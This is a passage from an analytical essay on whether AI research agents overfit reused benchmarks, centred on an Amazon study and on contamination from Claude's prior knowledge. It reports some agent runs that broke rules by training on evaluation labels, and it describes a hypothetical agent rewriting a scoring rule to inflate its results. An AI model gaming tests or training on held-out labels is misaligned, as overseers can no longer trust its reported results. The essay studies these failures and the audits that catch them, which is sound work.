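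The compression test has the advantage of needing no new labeled examples, because it compares the explorer and the reproducer on the old validation set. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, point out that fresh test sets from the same source are usually unavailable for established benchmarks, and that substitutes may contain a different mix of data. A lower score on a substitute could then mean either overfitting or harder examples.

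Their own solution also uses only the original test set. They shift test images slightly to find versions that the model gets wrong, then weight these errors to get a second estimate of the ordinary error rate. If the model is independent of the test set, the two estimates should agree. A large disagreement suggests overfitting. The method detected that ImageNet classifiers had fitted their training images, but found no sign that two well-known designs had overfitted the test images. It can check a finished model without retraining it, but it requires a way to alter examples without changing their correct labels.

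Compression could also keep a holdout set from becoming less reliable through repeated use. A team could use reproducers for routine checks of promising models and keep the holdout for the final check.

A holdout score can fail to reveal that an agent trained on the evaluation data. Five of the flight-delay runs broke the rules by adding the labeled evaluation data to their training data. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on hidden flights, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The evaluation flights came from the same year as the hidden ones, so training on them may well have produced better predictions. A simple check for a large gap between evaluation and holdout scores missed two runs that had trained on evaluation labels and would have thrown out two that had done nothing wrong. A reproducer without the extra data would probably have failed to match the highest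 scores among the five runs, which would have exposed the problem.

For that purpose, though, it's easier to read the code. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check whether agents' code exploited the evaluation labels, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of human reviewers in 197 of 214 cases. Fifteen of its 17 errors were missed exploits, so it would need to be combined with other checks. *RSI-Master* (2026) includes a more detailed checklist for auditing agents, which covers test questions in the training data, paraphrased test questions and training targets built from failed tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend keeping the labels behind a scoring program so that agents cannot train on them, as the Amazon researchers did in their ordinary runs.

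The compression test takes more compute than any of these. Besides the compressor's work, the reproducer must train a new model for every checkpoint, and may train it up to three times. On ImageNet, with ten-minute runs on eight GPUs, this takes up to four GPU-hours per checkpoint. That is manageable after a search of several hundred similar runs, particularly if only the final model needs checking. Detecting a one-point drift with eight reproducers would take at least eight more training runs. For a model that takes weeks to train, even one reproduction would take about as much compute as the original, while scoring the finished model on fresh data requires no training.

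## Prior knowledge of the benchmark inside the language model

Claude learned from public text, much of it written after researchers had spent years comparing models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SST-2. It may therefore hold information about the validation sets that never passes through the short prompt or the one-bit feedback. The experiments give fairly good evidence that agents did not use memorized examples, but much weaker evidence against a subtler form of contamination, in which Claude tends to choose recipes that researchers had already selected on the same test sets.

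### Memorized examples and inherited recipes

Theorem 1 requires a decoder that would have been the same whatever the validation set contained. In output compression, the decoder includes Claude, whose weights would probably have been slightly different if CIFAR-10 had contained other test images.

Claude may have memorized validation examples or their labels. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, mentions that GPT-4's base model could write out several more rows of a popular dataset about the Titanic when given the first few. A research agent could exploit such memories only by writing them into its training script, along with some way to recognize each example. That is conceivable for SST-2's short film reviews but much harder for photographs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also published the human preferences in HH-RLHF and may have trained Claude on some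 of them.

Claude may also have learned recipes that suit the validation set, even if it remembers none of the examples. Researchers tried a huge number of designs on CIFAR-10's test pictures, published the ones that scored well and built on each other's work. Arora and Zhang point out that each published model carries some information about the test set, and newer models inherit it. If a technique became popular partly because it happened to suit those pictures, Claude will tend to recommend it, and it will again score better on them than it would on new pictures.

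In the Amazon Science post, Roth argues that world knowledge doesn't count toward a description's length, because one could have written it down without looking at the data. That is true of an explanation of gradient descent, but not of a technique that researchers kept because of its scores on the benchmark.

### Why the holdout scores cannot settle the matter

Bertran and colleagues note that validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets, which is consistent with agents not exploiting memorized data. But on most of the tasks, both sets are halves of the same public evaluation data, such as CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. If Claude's recipes suit those pictures well enough to inflate accuracy by one point, they will inflate it by about the same amount on both halves, and the gap will stay near zero. Comparing the explorer with the reproducer doesn't reveal this inflation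 either, because both are Claude and start with the same knowledge.

Because the split was random, Claude could not have known which pictures would land in which half. Theorem 1 therefore still limits the difference between accuracy on the validation half and accuracy on the whole public test set, since Hoeffding's inequality also holds for random draws from a fixed pool. Contamination undermines only the next step, the inference from the public test set to new pictures. The experiments can therefore show that an agent's own search adds little overfitting, but not how much overfitting the agent inherited from the field. This is a problem for the larger argument, since the original puzzle was why the field's own results held up.

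### Whether Claude can stand in for Rip van Winkle

Arora and Zhang's imaginary referee knows nothing discovered after the test set was created, so researchers could even draw the test set after giving the referee the description. Claude, however, has knowledge from after the test set's creation for every public dataset in the study.

Prior knowledge shortens the CIFAR-10 prompt, which asks for "BatchNorm" in a single word, whereas Arora and Zhang needed about 100 bits to define it. They do allow a description to refer to a technique by a book's ISBN and a page number, as long as the referee already knew the book. "BatchNorm" works like such a reference, but the technique was published six years after CIFAR-10.

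Counting the bits needed to describe the technique would loosen the guarantee considerably. Adding 100 bits for just one technique to the 24 already counted for a seventh improvement would raise the ladder's limit on CIFAR-10 from 4.7 to 9.6 points.

This accounting may be too strict, because later knowledge does harm only if it depends on the validation examples. WikiText-103 appeared in 2016, before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A referee who knew nothing published since then would need an explanation of nearly every abbreviation in the 64-token WikiText-103 prompt. But the study took its validation text from WikiText-103's training portion, while published results normally use the standard evaluation sets. Those results are unlikely to have favored techniques that happened to suit the study's validation text, so Claude is probably close to unbiased on this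 task. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the hard cases, because researchers compared their models on the same examples that the study used for validation.

### The authors' two replies

Part of Bertran and colleagues' argument against contamination is that explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model. An agent that knew all the labels and used them immediately would have started with a nearly perfect score, and none did.

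The stress test weakens this reply. Its explorers had the validation files from the start but usually overfitted only later in a run, so an agent can evidently have the answers for many rounds before using them.

Gradual improvement is no evidence against inherited recipes. An agent that has read about 30 useful techniques will probably try a few at a time, and its score will rise as it finds the ones that work within a ten-minute training run. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improved all three of their public starting recipes without human help during the search by combining and transferring known techniques. They proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer.

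The researchers also reply that reproducers fail when the prompt becomes very short. This is good evidence that reproducers don't rely on memorized answers, because one that did would hardly need a prompt. But the researchers ran the shortening experiment only on WikiText-103, and their empty-prompt runs left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where contamination is most likely.

A failure at eight tokens also doesn't rule out recipes inherited from earlier work. Claude may already know the techniques and still need more than eight tokens to be told which ones to use. Its knowledge of them may reflect years of scores on the same test set.

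### A dataset that Claude cannot have memorized

The synthetic gene-expression data avoid both problems. A program generated them for the study, so Claude cannot have memorized the examples, and no researcher had published recipes selected using them. The short prompts passed at all four checkpoints.

The ladder guarantee is also most convincing here, because it needs no assumption about what Claude read during training. With 95% confidence, the final model's true accuracy is at least 72.8%. If the ladder explorer's first model was about as accurate as the full-score explorer's (57.3%), at least 14 points of the improvement were real.

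One possible leak is a file called prepare.py. According to the paper, this file generates these data, and the explorer's instructions tell it to read a file of that name. The explorer may therefore have seen how the program makes the data, and with the program's random seed it could perhaps have regenerated the validation labels. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which draws on more than a decade of Kaggle contests, lists reversing a synthetic data generator among the known kinds of leakage. But the explorer probably did not have the labels, because it scored only 75%. With them it could have reached 100%, and even without them a perfect classifier would have reached about 92%, since 8% of the labels are wrong. Knowing only the general form of the generator would not cause overfitting, because that knowledge concerns the source of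 the data, not particular examples.

Short prompts can evidently work without contamination, at least on this task. But the task may be unusually easy to describe, because the program builds all 20,000 features from hidden factors, and data from a simple generator is likely to have a short recipe that works. Bertran and colleagues report that on simple tabular tasks the compressor writes one sentence naming a pipeline from scikit-learn, a standard software library. Synthetic pictures in a style for which nobody has published a recipe would have been a harder control.

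### Downloaded networks

The ban on downloaded networks for ImageNet removes another possible source of prior knowledge, since their developers may have trained them on the validation images. The researchers allowed such networks on some other tasks. The SST-2 prompt starts from DistilBERT, and the HH-RLHF models build on GPT-2.

Developers of other agents have taken similar precautions. *MLE-bench* had to create new test sets for old competitions, and some of these may consist of labeled training examples that Kaggle had released. Public datasets and networks may already have incorporated those examples, so *CoMind* (2025), a system of agents that work on Kaggle problems in parallel, restricted its agents' access to public datasets.

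The ban on ImageNet rules out pretrained weights, but an explorer that trains from scratch can still choose an architecture that became standard because of its ImageNet scores.

### Measurements of contamination in other agents

*MLE-bench* tested for contamination in three ways, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first test measured the model's familiarity with each competition as the average probability that its base model gave to each token of the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. The second test used rewritten versions of all 75 competition descriptions that hid where the tasks came from. The agent won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The third test compared medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition and found no plagiarism.

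These results are some evidence against outright copying, but the disguise test was not very sensitive. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so a true fall of about two points, or a quarter of the medals, could have gone unnoticed. An agent could also recognize the type of problem in a disguised competition and recall what usually wins. The researchers acknowledged that it is difficult to detect when an agent reuses high-level strategies, and they did not claim that the results would hold for later models.

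*ReproBAIT* (2026), a newer study of a task much closer to the reproducer's, did find signs of recall. Its agents rebuilt published AI tools for biology, sometimes from the full paper and sometimes from only its abstract. They did well even with only the abstract, so the researchers checked whether the agents were recalling the details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the records of 72 attempts for implementation details missing from the supplied material. It found clear evidence of recall in seven attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17.

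The rate depended heavily on the tool. Sonnet flagged 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild PMPNN, but only four of 24 and three of 24 for the other two tools. The exact counts are uncertain because the labels come from an automated judge. For RFD3, one of the other two tools, the researchers measured literal copying and found that at most 0.3% of the agents' code matched the original in runs of 25 tokens or more. Agents can apparently recall how a method works without reproducing its code, which is how a reproducer would use an inherited recipe.

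Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal its prior knowledge of a benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeated published analyses of how language models work internally. The paper reports signs of memorization even though Claude never stated during its analysis that it recognized a well-known task, and it warns that such recall is easy to overlook without an explicit test. The Amazon explorers' reasoning logs are therefore worth searching for mentions of published results, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model lacked prior knowledge.

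Recent models may have been exposed to more benchmark material than GPT-4o was. *AgentGA* (2026) acknowledges that its underlying models may have seen feature-engineering recipes or complete solutions for the Kaggle competitions used in its tests. Its developers therefore compare methods that use the same language model, so that each has the same prior exposure. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but for the Amazon study the exposure itself needs to be measured.

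Some developers now deliberately train models on this kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) collected Kaggle competitions, turned them into tasks in the style of MLE-bench, and trained its language models on records of agents solving them. The agent that solved the tasks could not see the answers to the held-out examples. But a model trained this way has practiced on public competitions as well as read about them, so it is harder to tell which of its habits are independent of a given benchmark.

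### Testing on data newer than the model

Bertran and colleagues propose a test on datasets collected after the language model's training ended, which would address both memorized examples and inherited recipes. Claude might still recommend batch normalization because of its old ImageNet scores, but those scores could not depend on which new photographs ended up in the validation set, so Claude would meet the requirement for an unbiased referee.

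*TML-Bench* (2026) shows that suitable tasks exist. It tests agents on tabular Kaggle competitions that began in late October 2025 or later, and includes only models whose stated knowledge cutoff came before then. The agents have no internet access, and the software scores their predictions against hidden labels.

A model may have seen test data that was released after its stated cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a study of an AI system on physics olympiad problems, points out that the cutoff date usually refers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers may add newer data in later stages, so contamination is possible whenever the test data came out before the model did. It is safer to use data released after the model, or a contest that is still running. *CoMind* entered eight ongoing Kaggle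 competitions, but its agents were designed to read other contestants' public discussions and code, so they did not rely on prior knowledge alone.

Neither project passed a strategy through a short prompt to a fresh agent, so apparently no one has yet run the compression test on new data. It need not be expensive, because the census survey behind Folktables is annual. The Amazon researchers used the answers from 2018. They could repeat the experiment, with a stricter pass mark, on answers published after Claude's release, drawing the training, validation and holdout sets from the same new year. For CIFAR-10 they would need to collect and label new pictures, but 10,000 would be enough for validation and holdout sets of the current size.

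## Other explanations for why reused benchmarks stay informative

Reused benchmarks stayed informative for years before research agents existed. Researchers have attributed this to models making similar predictions, large numbers of classes, limited adaptation and large test sets. All four explanations are compatible with compressibility, and the Amazon experiments can only partly distinguish them from it. Studies of hyperparameter search show that even a choice that takes nine bits to describe can overfit a small validation set.

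### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main evidence about human researchers comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection behind the original dataset. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They then scored models from roughly a decade of research on the old and new images.

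All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
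| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, these gains should have shrunk on the new test sets, especially for the latest models.

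Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images. They asked online workers whether each candidate photograph showed its supposed class, and built three ImageNet test sets with different levels of agreement. In the set where an average of 73% of workers accepted each photograph, close to the rate for the original images, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old set. With 85% agreement they scored 3.2 points lower, and with 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. A small change in how people select photographs can change accuracy by 14 points.

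The study rules out the possibility that most of the measured progress was false, but not every kind of overfitting. The researchers acknowledge that reuse could have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. The slopes are also less reassuring than they seem, because harder images tend to widen the gaps between models whose accuracy was close to 100%. For example, if harder images doubled every model's error, errors of 2% and 10% would become 4% and 20%, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 16. A slope above 1 could therefore hide a little overfitting by the later models.

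### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. It uses the public part for the leaderboard during the contest and the private part to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

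The study found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points in either direction. Five contests had larger differences, but one used a non-random split and the other four had very small or repetitive test data. One of those four had only 90 examples in its public test set, and another drew about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. In the contest with the most submissions, more than 35,000, public and private scores matched closely even among the top 10% of submissions.

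Closer analysis found signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps between the two scores were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would be expected from adaptive reuse. But the statistical test assumed that submissions were independent, and with very large test sets even tiny gaps are statistically significant. In one popular contest, the public scores of the best submissions were about one point too high.

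Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Three of the eight Amazon validation sets have only 5,000.

Contestants can still overfit if they tune to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, and placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

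### Leaderboards for language models

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased benchmark questions. The models' rankings stayed largely the same, but the paper concludes that benchmarks may overestimate what models can do. This resembles the ImageNet result. However, paraphrasing is a weaker test than collecting new data, because a model that has memorized an answer may still recognize the reworded question.

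*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes misleadingly high scores on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high.

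The paper also found that even limited additional Arena data could improve performance on ArenaHard, a related test set, by up to 112% in relative terms. It concludes that companies were overfitting to the Arena instead of improving their models' general quality.

Compressibility does not protect against this second problem, because a short description limits only how much a model can benefit from which examples happened to be in the test set. Suppose voters prefer long answers with many headings. "Write long answers with headings" is a very short strategy, and it would win votes on new questions as well as old ones without making the model more capable.

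Small leads can be meaningless even without hidden selection. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant. The leaderboard can still be informative about large differences, since models far apart in the ranking may differ clearly.

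### Candidate models make similar predictions

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that researchers test many models that make nearly the same mistakes. A near-copy of a model already tested has little chance of scoring higher by luck.

In the earlier example, 20 spam filters that are each 90% accurate are scored on 1,000 messages. If they make their mistakes independently, any two will be both right or both wrong on 82% of messages, and the winner's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. If any two are instead both right or both wrong on 98% of messages, the winner's score will be only about 0.6 points too high on average.

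Average agreement among 66 ImageNet models was 85%. It would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 models from an automated search for CIFAR-10 designs. The search used earlier results to guide later trials, much as a research agent does. These models were 96.8% accurate on average and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 93.8% if their mistakes had been independent.

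Agreement between models increases the number that researchers can safely test. With 50,000 ImageNet images, the ordinary union bound allows up to 257,397 models, chosen in advance, with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of the truth. The observed agreement raises this limit about fourfold. The limit rises to around 100 million if some images are also assumed to be easy for every model and models make independent mistakes on the rest. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly.

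Yang and Chen show that a high rate of agreement can overstate the protection. They trained five variants of the language model Qwen2.5 and scored them on GSM8K (1,319 math problems) and MMLU (14,042 questions on many subjects). With all questions pooled, the variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.89. But the final score weighted the two benchmarks equally, so GSM8K contributed 91% of the random variation. The variants were less alike on GSM8K, so the correlation between their final scores was only 0.46. In a range of scenarios, selecting the best of 27 related variants required the same correction as selecting the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

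Similarity complements compressibility. A short description limits how many models the search could have produced, and similarity means many of those are near duplicates. Mania and colleagues note that their method can also tighten compression-based guarantees, such as the one for the ladder mechanism.

Similarity between models does not by itself rule out overfitting. Suppose someone corrects a finished classifier's answers on 50 of 5,000 validation images. The new model agrees with the old one on 99% of the validation images and on all new images, but its validation accuracy is one percentage point higher. Listing the 50 corrections takes several hundred bits, so the list would not fit within a 24-bit limit like the one under the ladder mechanism.

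Bertran and colleagues call similarity "distinct from, but compatible with" their explanation. Their experiments do not separate the two, because if most competent models make similar predictions, a reproducer could match the explorer even with a somewhat different recipe. A better test would hold description length constant and vary similarity. An explorer could pick the best-scoring of 1,000 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights. Specifying the chosen seed takes about ten bits for any network. If similarity matters, the winning score should be more inflated for networks whose predictions change a lot from seed to seed.

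### Many classes make false gains harder

The coin-flip attack works well partly because there are only two possible labels, so flipping guesses that score below chance gives guesses that score above it. With ten classes, a low score is less useful because each wrong answer leaves nine possible labels.

If 500 random guessers vote on 5,000 random labels, and each vote is weighted by how far the guesser's score is above or below average, validation accuracy with two classes rises from 50% to about 62%. With ten classes, it rises from 10% to only about 16%, half the false gain from the same number of scores.

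Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that for m equally likely classes, n examples and k scores, with k well below n/m, the false gain from any attack is at most of the order of √(k·log n/(mn)). The number of scores an attacker needs for a given false gain thus grows at least roughly in proportion to m. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible in the multiclass case.

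Real analysts start with a trained model rather than random guesses, and a good model removes much of this protection. An ImageNet model may effectively narrow a photograph down to two of the 1,000 classes, leaving the attacker with nearly a coin flip. Feldman and colleagues used this narrowing in their best attack, which gained about three percentage points after 5,000 scores on the 50,000 ImageNet images. Weighted voting on the same number of two-class coin flips would gain about 12.

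This explanation also complements compressibility. The number of classes affects how much false accuracy an attacker can get from each score, but it doesn't change the limit in Theorem 1.

The Amazon results are a partial test of this explanation, because the tasks range from two classes to 1,000. Validation and holdout scores stayed close even on Folktables and SST-2, which have two classes each. Having many classes can't be the whole explanation, but it may have helped limit overfitting on ImageNet. The researchers could check whether the number of classes matters by grouping CIFAR-10's ten classes into animals and vehicles and repeating the search, although the task would also become easier, with fewer uncertain predictions.

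### Analysts adapt in limited ways

The worst-case attacker remembers every score and combines them perfectly. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models two less powerful kinds of analyst. A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets old results, while a *conservative* analyst gives early results the most weight and changes their approach less and less over time.

The majority-vote attack would be much weaker if the analyst forgot most of the scores. An analyst who remembers the last ten of 500 scores can combine only ten guessers, which reduces the false gain on 5,000 labels from ten points to about 1.4.

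For a progressive analyst, let λ be the share of past information that survives each round. If a suitable algorithm supplies the scores, the error after t rounds with one score each is at most of the order of √(K·log t/n), where

K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

If half the information survives each round, K is 1. If 90% survives, K is about 22, and if 99% survives, about 458. As long as λ stays fixed, error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a very long search has only slightly more error than a short one. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for conservative analysts, using added noise.

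This explanation overlaps with compressibility. The proof for progressive analysts replaces the real analyst with one who has seen only the most recent answers, and then uses a compression argument. The analyst's choices depend on little information because the influence of older answers has mostly faded.

Research agents probably don't forget in this way. The Amazon explorer kept a table of all its results and could reread it. Even an agent that forgot its scores would have the current training script, which contains every edit it kept because of those scores. The group-by-group attack on one-bit feedback uses such retained edits, so it needs no memory of earlier scores.

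The ladder experiment tests a different limit on adaptation. Explorers did equally well with one bit per model, so they evidently didn't need the full scores, but explorers that received full scores may still have used the extra information. To test forgetting, the researchers could delete results more than ten rounds old from the explorer's records and see whether performance or overfitting changed. They could also change one past score slightly and measure how quickly its effect on the agent's choices disappears.

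Limited adaptation may protect less against overfitting when a benchmark reports several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that can rank models under any weighting of criteria such as accuracy and cost. In the worst case, the size of the test set needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria over a certain range. Reporting only which model is approximately best still requires a large test set when there are many criteria. The paper demonstrates attacks on data from four language-model benchmarks but does not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Every Amazon task had a single metric, so the success of one-bit feedback may not carry over to benchmarks with several criteria.

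### Large test sets and few real decisions

A long search may contain only a few decisions that depend on validation scores. Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, and many of the rejected changes may have been obvious failures. If the validation set is large enough, luck will rarely change those few decisions.

Suppose a developer makes ten decisions, each between two equally good models, and always keeps the one with the higher score on 5,000 examples. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of examples, each decision adds about 0.11 points of false gain on average. The ten decisions together add about 1.1 points, or about 0.4 points with 50,000 examples. But the false gain is close to zero if one model in each pair is truly better by one point. Large test sets and large real improvements therefore both help keep a reused benchmark informative.

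Recht and colleagues suggested a related explanation in 2019. Researchers typically train networks by similar methods on the same data and discard those that fit the training set badly. The number of different models they could actually submit may therefore be small enough for the ordinary union bound to cover them all.

This explanation amounts to compressibility. Ten decisions with four options each lead to about a million possible models, so 20 bits are enough to specify one. Theorem 1 then limits overfitting to 4.2 points with 5,000 validation examples and 1.3 points with 50,000. The Amazon experiments can't separate the two explanations because both depend on the number of bits per validation example. They can give a better count of the bits, though, because measuring a prompt's length is easier than deciding which of a researcher's many choices were real decisions.

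### Hyperparameter search does overfit

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training a model. Automated searches try many combinations and keep the one with the best validation score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that developers commonly run such searches on the test set itself, and that how much this can overfit depends on how strongly the settings affect accuracy.

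*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines *overtuning* as the test performance a search loses by moving on from a better earlier choice. Suppose the first hyperparameter combination has a test error of 20%, a later one with the best validation score so far has 16%, and the final choice, with the best validation score overall, has 17%. The search loses one of the four points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 25%.

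Overtuning differs from the gap between validation and test scores that the Amazon study measures. A validation score can be too high even when the search picked the best model, so overtuning is the more relevant measure for a developer who only wants a good model.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven large collections of past searches. They left out the 38.5% of runs that barely improved test performance, because relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement is small. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first one tried. Rates varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

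Small datasets were much riskier. In one collection, each search tried 500 random combinations on two-class tasks. For the simplest type of model, tuned for accuracy with a fifth of the data set aside for validation, the estimated gap between validation and test accuracy was 3.0 points with 100 validation examples and about 0.5 points with 1,000. The gaps were about two points larger for CatBoost, a more flexible method.

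The winner of 500 combinations drawn in advance takes only nine bits to describe, far fewer than a 32-token prompt can hold. Theorem 1 still allows a gap of 22 points with 100 validation examples and seven with 1,000, so the observed overfitting is consistent with the theory. The overfitting does contradict a literal reading of the Amazon paper's title, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A short description protects well against overfitting only when the validation set is large enough, and the validation sets in Amazon's ordinary runs were much larger than these.

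Random search also overfits, even though it doesn't adapt to earlier scores, because it picks the highest of many scores. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, methods that use earlier scores to choose the next trial overtuned slightly more often, but with smaller losses when it happened. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Schröder and others in which such methods had larger gaps between validation and test scores than random search, and the part of the gap due to adaptation could persist with larger validation sets.

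Bertran and colleagues present their stress test as an agent's version of overtuning. The comparison is poor because their explorers could train on the validation examples, while an ordinary hyperparameter search uses only the validation scores. A closer comparison would give random search the same number of trials and the same small validation set as the explorer. Random search cannot learn from earlier scores, so a larger gap for the explorer would suggest that adaptation, and not just choosing the best-scoring trial, caused some of the overfitting.

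## Validation and test scores in other studies of research agents

In most other studies of research agents, at least part of the agents' gains carried over to fresh data. One result from Meta appears to contradict Amazon's. Meta's agents would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their Kaggle attempts if their final submissions had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. Meta's later work attributes this gap to unreliable validation scores. Some agents in other studies have also fitted their test data or looked up published answers, and short descriptions protect against only some of these failures.

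### Medals lost in the final choice

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 22 of the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU. It wrote programs that trained models, kept revising the promising programs, and then submitted the one with the best validation score. An attempt earned a medal if its test score would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard. The best agents earned medals in about 47% of attempts.

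The researchers then looked at all the programs' test scores, which the agents had never seen. Picking each agent's final program by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points according to the paper's introduction, and by 9 to 11.6 points according to its detailed results. This difference is called the *selection gap*.

Using test scores to guide the search as well brought the total gain to between 9.4 and 16.6 points. For the two agents that explored more widely, a better final choice helped as much as using test scores throughout. For the two greedy agents, which always built on the best program so far, it closed more than 60% of the gap. Most of the loss therefore came from the final choice, after the agent had already written a better program.

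When Toledo and colleagues extended the search to 90 hours, validation scores kept rising but test results eventually fell, which they called overfitting. One agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then declined.

The selection gap overstates how much an agent could gain from better validation, because the best test score is partly luck. Suppose an agent has ten models that are all 90% accurate and make independent errors on 1,000 test examples. Better validation could not help, since the models are equally good. Yet the highest test score would be about 91.5% on average, which leaves a selection gap of about 1.5 points without any overfitting. Medals can magnify such differences, because a tiny improvement may be enough to cross the medal threshold on a crowded leaderboard.

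The Amazon study instead measured the difference between a model's validation and holdout scores. Its software also scored every model on the same validation set, while Toledo's agents wrote their own validation code and reported their own scores. Those agents usually divided the training data into five parts and tested on each in turn.

### Four ways to report a false 93%

Several faults can make a validation score too high. For example, a spam filter might classify 90% of all mail correctly, and 900 of 1,000 validation messages. After working on it for a day, an agent reports a validation score of 93%, but the filter is no better on new mail.

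| Cause | How the score reaches 93% | Would the same code show a lower score on fresh mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The program stores the right answers to 30 messages that the filter got wrong | Yes |
| Noisy selection | The agent tries 700 equally good filters with independent errors and keeps the luckiest | Yes |
| Faulty validation code | A bug skips 32 messages that the filter would have got wrong, leaving 900 right out of 968 | No, if it skips similar messages there |
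| Gamed metric | The agent rewrites the scoring rule to accept any answer on borderline messages, which forgives 30 mistakes | No |

A limit on description length works best against memorization, because a short training recipe has little room for a list of 30 corrections.

Compression protects less against noisy selection, because ten bits are enough to pick one filter out of 700. As with hyperparameter search, a larger validation set is the better protection.

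Theorem 1 compares a model's validation loss with its true loss under one scoring rule, so it doesn't cover bugs or gamed metrics. If the rule is wrong, the two losses can agree perfectly and both be misleading. The remedy is to prevent the agent from controlling the scoring code and to check that the code works.

### How AIRA2 scores its agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) was Meta's reply to the overfitting result, and some of the same researchers worked on both. The team suspected that the earlier agents had been guided by unreliable scores. Agents that chose their own validation examples could get high scores from a lucky split, and a bug could have the same effect when agents wrote their own scoring code.

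The researchers give a real example of such a bug, from a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. The agent's program stored the three outcomes as words but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned a perfect loss of 0.0 whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would rank the program as unbeatable and submit it at the end.

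AIRA2 takes scoring away from the agent:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly divide the labeled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Every run uses the same split.
2. The agent sees the training labels only.
3. When the agent submits a program, separate software scores it on the search data and returns the score.
4. After the search, the software submits the program that does best on the data reserved for the final choice. Those data have played no part in the search.

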